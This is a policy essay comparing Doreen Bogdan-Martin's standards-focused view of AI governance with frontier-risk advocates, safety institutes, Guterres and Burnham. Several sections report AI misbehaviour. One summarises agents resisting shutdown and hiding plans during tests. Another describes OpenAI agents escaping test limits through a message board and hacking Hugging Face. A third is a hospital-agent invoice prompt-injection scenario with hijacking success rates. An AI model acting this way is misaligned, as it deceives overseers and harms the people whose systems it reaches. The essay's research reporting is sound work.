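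JD Vance, the US vice president, pressed that last point at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to Bloomberg Law. The word "excessive" makes his warning hard to dispute, just as "right" does in her call for the right balance. He also argued that large companies sometimes ask for safety rules because the rules protect them from competitors and, in a claim that is easier to check, that the cost of complying with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had led some small firms to block European users.

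*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Many of the apps that left were ones few people would have missed. The larger loss, in the researchers' account, came from apps that were never launched, since developers can't tell beforehand which will succeed. Using an economic model, they estimated that the long-run benefit to app users fell by about a third. That estimate depends on the model and excludes any gains in privacy. The GDPR also applied to tiny developers, whereas a law covering only the largest AI models would not.

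The evidence on the other side is older and comes from a less closely related field. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer tracked how much American manufacturing industries spent on complying with pollution rules and how much they later spent on research. A 1% rise in compliance spending was associated with a rise of about 0.15% in research spending. They found little sign of more patents, so the extra research may have been mostly aimed at meeting the rules.

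*The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (2017), by Knut Blind, Sören Petersen and Cesare Riillo, is closer to Bogdan-Martin's position. The study used survey data on German firms to measure how efficiently they turned spending into innovation. In uncertain markets, formal standards raised that efficiency and regulation lowered it, while in settled markets the effects were reversed. AI is surely an uncertain market, so if the result carries over, it supports her confidence in standards but offers less support for her position on law.

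None of these studies is about AI regulation. The strongest argument for the "false choice" view comes instead from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, who argues that Europe trails the United States in technology mainly because its capital markets are divided, its bankruptcy laws are harsh and it attracts less foreign talent. Even if she is right, regulation could still be a smaller cause. "A delicate balance" describes the evidence better than "enabler" does. Broad laws probably reduce innovation somewhat, especially among small firms, but that loss may be acceptable if they address a serious enough danger.

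### Countries with different rules, or none

Bogdan-Martin worries more about countries adopting incompatible rules than about the total amount of regulation. AFP interviewed her in July 2025, just after President Trump had published an AI plan with more than 90 proposals, many of them to deregulate. She called for "a global approach" and said that the European, Chinese and American approaches needed to "dialogue". Asked whether deregulation concerned her, she said she was "still trying to digest" the plan. She added that the world still had to work out "how much regulation, how little regulation, is needed". The Trump administration was backing her for re-election at the time, which may have made her reluctant to criticise the plan.

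The same American plan also acknowledged a patchwork of state laws and sought a more unified approach at home, according to *White House's AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters. But different rules have an advantage, because governments can compare the results, whereas a mistaken global rule would apply everywhere. Bogdan-Martin said in May 2024 that no one size fits all. Standards could reconcile this with her global approach. For example, countries could agree on how to label a deepfake even if one banned unlabelled political clips and another allowed them.

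Her other warning is about countries with no AI policy at all, though she has become less precise about how many there are. In April 2024 she said that only 15 per cent of *respondents* to an ITU survey had an AI policy. The following month she said that 85 per cent of ITU's members had no AI regulations or policies. In July 2025 she told AFP that 85 per cent of countries had no policies or strategies, and she gave a similar figure in GZERO Media's *AI for Good depends on global cooperation, says ITU's Doreen Bogdan-Martin*. If only half of the 193 members had answered the survey, 15 per cent would be about 14 countries, and it would be unknown how many of the rest had a policy. The share has probably also changed after more than a year of active policymaking.

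A country without an AI policy may still have laws that apply to AI. For example, a hospital that harms a patient through bad software may be liable under ordinary medical law. Bogdan-Martin's underlying concern is still reasonable, because a government with no AI policy probably has few people who could judge a system before buying it. But that is a better argument for training officials than for any particular regulation.

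### The American objection

The United States spent much of 2026 opposing global AI governance. *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reported that in June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told governments to see AI "through the lens of opportunity" and offered "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press G20 countries not to create new AI oversight bodies. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also wanted to rename AI "super intelligence", according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026). That probably explains the odd wording of the American proposal at ITU.

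Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that international dialogue must not drift into global governance, and that nothing justified pausing AI or restricting it through new global structures. He said countries should instead build their own capacity to understand and use it, according to Anadolu's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

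Defenders of ITU can reply that standards are not central control, because companies' engineers help write them and no country has to adopt them. Onoe argues that open standards leave countries free to choose whom to buy from and on what terms. The American position also seems to allow for such standards. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Fiona Alexander (2026), who used to handle internet governance for the US government, describes the United States as a defender of the multistakeholder model for the internet, against Russian and Chinese support for government control. Governments at Doha also agreed to advance AI standards, as CircleID reported.

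The reply is convincing for a file format, but less so once governments write standards into law. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. A voluntary ITU standard could therefore become compulsory in countries that had little say in it. Identity standards also require somebody to issue credentials and decide when to cancel them. If governments controlled the issuers, they could shut out a dissident's agent as easily as a fraudster's. An American official could accept that a standard is voluntary and still want to know who would run the system built on it.

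The reply also covers only part of what Bogdan-Martin asks for. She told AFP that the world urgently needed "the right framework in place" and a global approach to regulation, which goes beyond file formats and certificates. Kratsios would presumably object to such an approach even if ITU wrote no more standards.

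## How her emphasis compares with frontier-risk advocates and the AI safety institutes

Many AI scientists would rank the dangers Bogdan-Martin describes in a different order. On 30 May 2023, five weeks before her first keynote on guardrails, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The statement included no remedy, which probably helps explain why people with such different interests all signed it.

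In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues have since explained how they think the disaster could happen. Companies train AI agents partly by rewarding them for reaching goals. They argue that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't finish the task afterwards. An agent that has also learned from human writing how people deceive each other might hide its plans during testing and act on them once it had more freedom. Bengio proposes an AI with no goals of its own, which would only explain what it observes and estimate probabilities. It could also check other agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would do serious harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

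He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Its February 2026 edition is more guarded than the 2023 statement. The experts judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control, but were improving at some of them, such as working alone for long periods. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes a good test result less reassuring. Bogdan-Martin could accept nearly all of the report, which also covers deepfakes, jobs and unequal access and recommends no particular policy.

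Five months later, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The incident appears in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to a British minister from Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee. The agents evaded the people testing them, though this was far short of a permanent loss of control.

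Some advocates want governments to stop the most dangerous work. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, told Canadian MPs that the priority was to "fully arrest the development" of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to openparliament.ca. He would prevent it nationally and internationally, and then regulate AI that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who now invests in AI and campaigns for its safety, called in New Delhi in February 2026 for a slowdown until scientists broadly agreed on safety, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He noted that some company leaders had also asked for a slowdown but felt unable to start one alone while rivals kept going. The heads of Nvidia and Meta, however, would rather press ahead at full speed, according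 to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### Where she agrees with them and where she stops

Bogdan-Martin has more in common with frontier-risk advocates than her 2025 remark about extinction suggests. Like them, she expects AI agents to build other agents with little oversight and thinks the technology is advancing faster than institutions can keep up. She and they also want countries to act together. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on keeping AI under human control, argued for this at the New Delhi meeting, saying that the harms cross borders, so governments have to make sure they "don't originate anywhere".

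Bogdan-Martin and the frontier-risk advocates worry about different systems. Her examples are nearly all of AI in use, such as a chatbot answering a pregnant woman or an app on a farm. The system may be ordinary, and the harm comes from a bad fit between it and its user. The frontier-risk advocates worry about a few models at a few companies, including some that nobody outside those companies has used. A remedy for one problem, such as better Kiswahili data or a ban on superintelligence, may do nothing for the other.

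Speakers at ITU's own summit have argued against her priorities. On 10 July 2025, two days after she ranked hasty deployment above extinction as a concern, ITU held a session there on governing advanced AI. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, argued for precautions against catastrophic risks "even if they are low probability or of unknown probability". Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said that waiting for evidence might not work because some dangers could appear so fast, and on such a scale, that nobody would see the harm until it was too late to act. He mentioned biological risks, advanced cyberattacks and AI that does its own research.

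Meserole's point is a difficulty for Bogdan-Martin's approach. When the livestock app failed, farmers noticed and stopped using it, and its developers could have retrained it. People usually improve standards in the same way, by learning from failures, but that doesn't help with a failure nobody can recover from. Standards can also be slow to write. One panellist at the session said formal ones typically take four to five years.

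Bogdan-Martin does not seem to have publicly backed or opposed a pause in AI development, limits on model capabilities, or a legal duty to test models. In the July 2026 keynote, she passed on a warning about losing control of AI but mentioned none of these measures.

The head of an international organisation can still use such language. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, told the New Delhi meeting that "occasionally we should actually pause" to test and audit AI systems, though he wasn't calling for a halt to frontier development. But the OECD has 38 members, mostly rich democracies, while Bogdan-Martin answers to 194 governments, including the US government, which rejects a pause outright.

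### What the institutes do

The British and American AI safety institutes study frontier risks by testing models. Britain turned an existing taskforce into its institute, and the United States put its own inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. Both governments announced their institutes around the time of the AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The British government listed ITU among the international organisations taking part, but only the countries and the EU signed.

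Neither institute started with legal power to demand access to a model. Companies give the testers access voluntarily, often shortly before release. Sometimes the testers get a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, so they can see what the model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards. They ask it expert questions, for instance about handling pathogens, and compare its answers with those of specialists. To measure hacking ability, they give it tools in a sealed-off computer network and count how many planted weaknesses it can exploit. They also look for prompts that get around its safeguards. The company receives the findings and may fix problems. The institute may then publish a summary that leaves out details that would help an attacker, but the company decides whether to release the model.

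The first joint test, published in November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases the American testers got past the built-in safeguards they tested. Anthropic had released the model before the results came out.

That month Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, described the American institute as "not a regulator". Her argument for it was very close to Bogdan-Martin's case for standards. "Safety breeds trust, which speeds adoption and leads to more innovation," she said in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, had said before Bletchley that "safety at the frontier means prosperity across the sector", according to Computer Weekly's *Michelle Donelan reaffirms UK's commitment to AI safety*. Bogdan-Martin therefore shares the institute founders' belief that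 safety helps innovation. But Raimondo was much stricter about releases. She said that nobody should release a system that governments can't certify as safe, though her institute had no way to enforce that.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias, which is one of Bogdan-Martin's main concerns. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept testing models for security risks under voluntary agreements.

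The British institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and he read two passages to MPs on 30 November 2026. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). According to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), the institute also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

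The institute was still a research organisation inside a ministry, and Burnham was asking companies to cooperate with it. Onwurah's letter in September had questioned whether voluntary commitments were enough, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. In the United States, technology executives signed a mainly self-regulatory agreement that same month at Trump's invitation, according to The Brussels Times. The US government does have compulsory powers over AI in other areas, such as the Commerce Department's power to restrict technology exports.

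Bogdan-Martin doesn't appear to have said publicly what she thinks of either institute, so any comparison has to be based on what each approach would do in practice.

### An agent that pays a hospital's bills

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, with a limit of $20,000 per invoice. A criminal's agent pretends to be the hospital's and asks the bank for $15,000. With an identity standard of the kind ITU is working on, the bank would detect the fake agent, because the criminal can't sign as the hospital. If the standard also covered spending limits, the bank would refuse a $45,000 request from the genuine agent.

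Now suppose the criminal sends the hospital an invoice containing a hidden message to the agent that a supplier has changed its bank account. The agent acts on it and orders a $15,000 payment to the criminal. The bank pays because the signature is valid and the amount is under the limit.

An institute's test could reveal that weakness beforehand. In January 2025 the American institute described testing the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against this kind of attack, which it called agent hijacking, in simulated workplaces that included a bank. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. The testers then wrote new attacks, the best of which worked 81% of the time, so the first figure alone would have made the model look much safer than it was.

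Newer models may resist far better, but a low rate can still matter. If an agent obeys one hidden instruction in 100, and criminals send the hospital 300 doctored invoices a year, it should expect to lose

300 × 0.01 = 3 payments a year.

If the model had recognised the test and been more careful than usual, the real number would be higher.

Some failures would get past both the standard and the test. Suppose the hospital tells its agent to save money by prioritizing bills that offer a discount for early payment. The caterer offers one but the only supplier of dialysis fluid doesn't, so the agent keeps putting off the fluid bill until the supplier stops delivering. The agent's credentials are valid, nobody has tricked it, and it has followed its instructions. A bookkeeper who knew what the fluid was for would probably have paid. This is the kind of harm from hasty deployment that Bogdan-Martin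 warned of in 2025.

A frontier-risk advocate would worry more about a model that behaved well in every test because it detected that it was being tested, and then misused its access to the hospital's systems. An identity standard would help only after somebody noticed the misuse.

### Guterres and Burnham

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has been much blunter than Bogdan-Martin, though he too answers to nearly all the world's governments. She listed no risks at the July 2026 Global Dialogue. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reports that Guterres described AI there as an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent". He also said this might be the last generation able to set the terms on which people live with machines.

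He was also more specific than she was about the dangers to children. He spoke of machines that pose as friends and steer children toward self-harm, and of abuse images "made at the touch of a button". He proposed a pledge under which no company would offer children an AI system without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. Companies could decline to sign, but he specified a test and who must pass it, which she did not do in her appeals. He also asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and a ban on weapons that kill without human control.

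On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General called for a global framework for managing AI risks. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to develop it within a year. The UN's own news report, carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), says he asked them to "begin discussions", which is much easier to achieve. The framework would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. He also said the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, that means slowing development whenever safety work falls behind. The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build these systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for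 cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Guterres could probably be frank because he was due to leave office at the end of December. Bogdan-Martin was still facing an election when she opened the Doha conference on 9 November. *国际电联秘书长呼吁共建普惠性数字未来* (汪, 2026) reports that she spoke there about technology outpacing institutions, the roughly two billion people still offline, and making technology affordable and trustworthy.

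Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, sounds more like Bogdan-Martin. His core principle, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". In July she had urged her audience "to stay in control". He also called one of his four guardrails an "AI for good" principle when he presented them to MPs. But she was telling people to use the agency they have, while he was warning that they may soon lose it because AI could start improving itself without human direction.

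Burnham's other guardrails are for people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, for developers to report incidents quickly, and for independent experts to check how developers manage the risks. He said those experts might work inside the AI companies. Having them there could fill a gap in the institutes' method, because a test shortly before release comes too late if a model escapes during development. He didn't propose a pause or tell MPs that the checks would be compulsory.

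He is also moving into setting international standards, which is part of ITU's work. The British institute is to publish details of new standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. One institute working with a group of large economies may well produce standards faster than ITU could, but most of ITU's members don't have their own seat at the G20.

### The countries outside the room

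The case for Bogdan-Martin's emphasis rests largely on those members. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion of AI. If the head of ITU spent her speeches on superintelligence, these countries would have one fewer prominent person asking why their people can't get online or why the tools they do get work badly. Experts in rich countries have made related complaints. Wendy Hall, who had chaired Britain's Office for AI, told a parliamentary committee before Bletchley that the country was "tunnelling in on safety and risk". She thought those risks were hypothetical compared with more immediate harms to society. Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal argued at ITU's 2025 session that harms to real people today were just as important.

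Including more countries can also make frontier models safer. The UN's scientific panel found that models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and it encouraged countries to test them in their own languages. Several safety institutes have tried this. In an exercise led by Singapore, with Kenya and Britain among the participants, testers tested two openly available models with more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, and found that safeguards varied by language. Criminals anywhere can type requests in Kiswahili, so weak safeguards in that language create risks everywhere, not only in East Africa.

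But people in poorer countries would also die in a global catastrophe, and they would have had even less say in causing it. Bogdan-Martin can represent them without ranking that danger below the others. Some of their leaders don't ignore it. At the Barbados summit, Mia Mottley, the country's prime minister, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier company's models in an emergency, and said it "has to be a condition of the sale". Participants also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), and in the same discussions they asked for shared computing power.

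Bogdan-Martin could make both requests without attacking a company or endorsing a ban. For example, she might invite the institutes to brief all 194 ITU members on their findings about the models those countries are buying.
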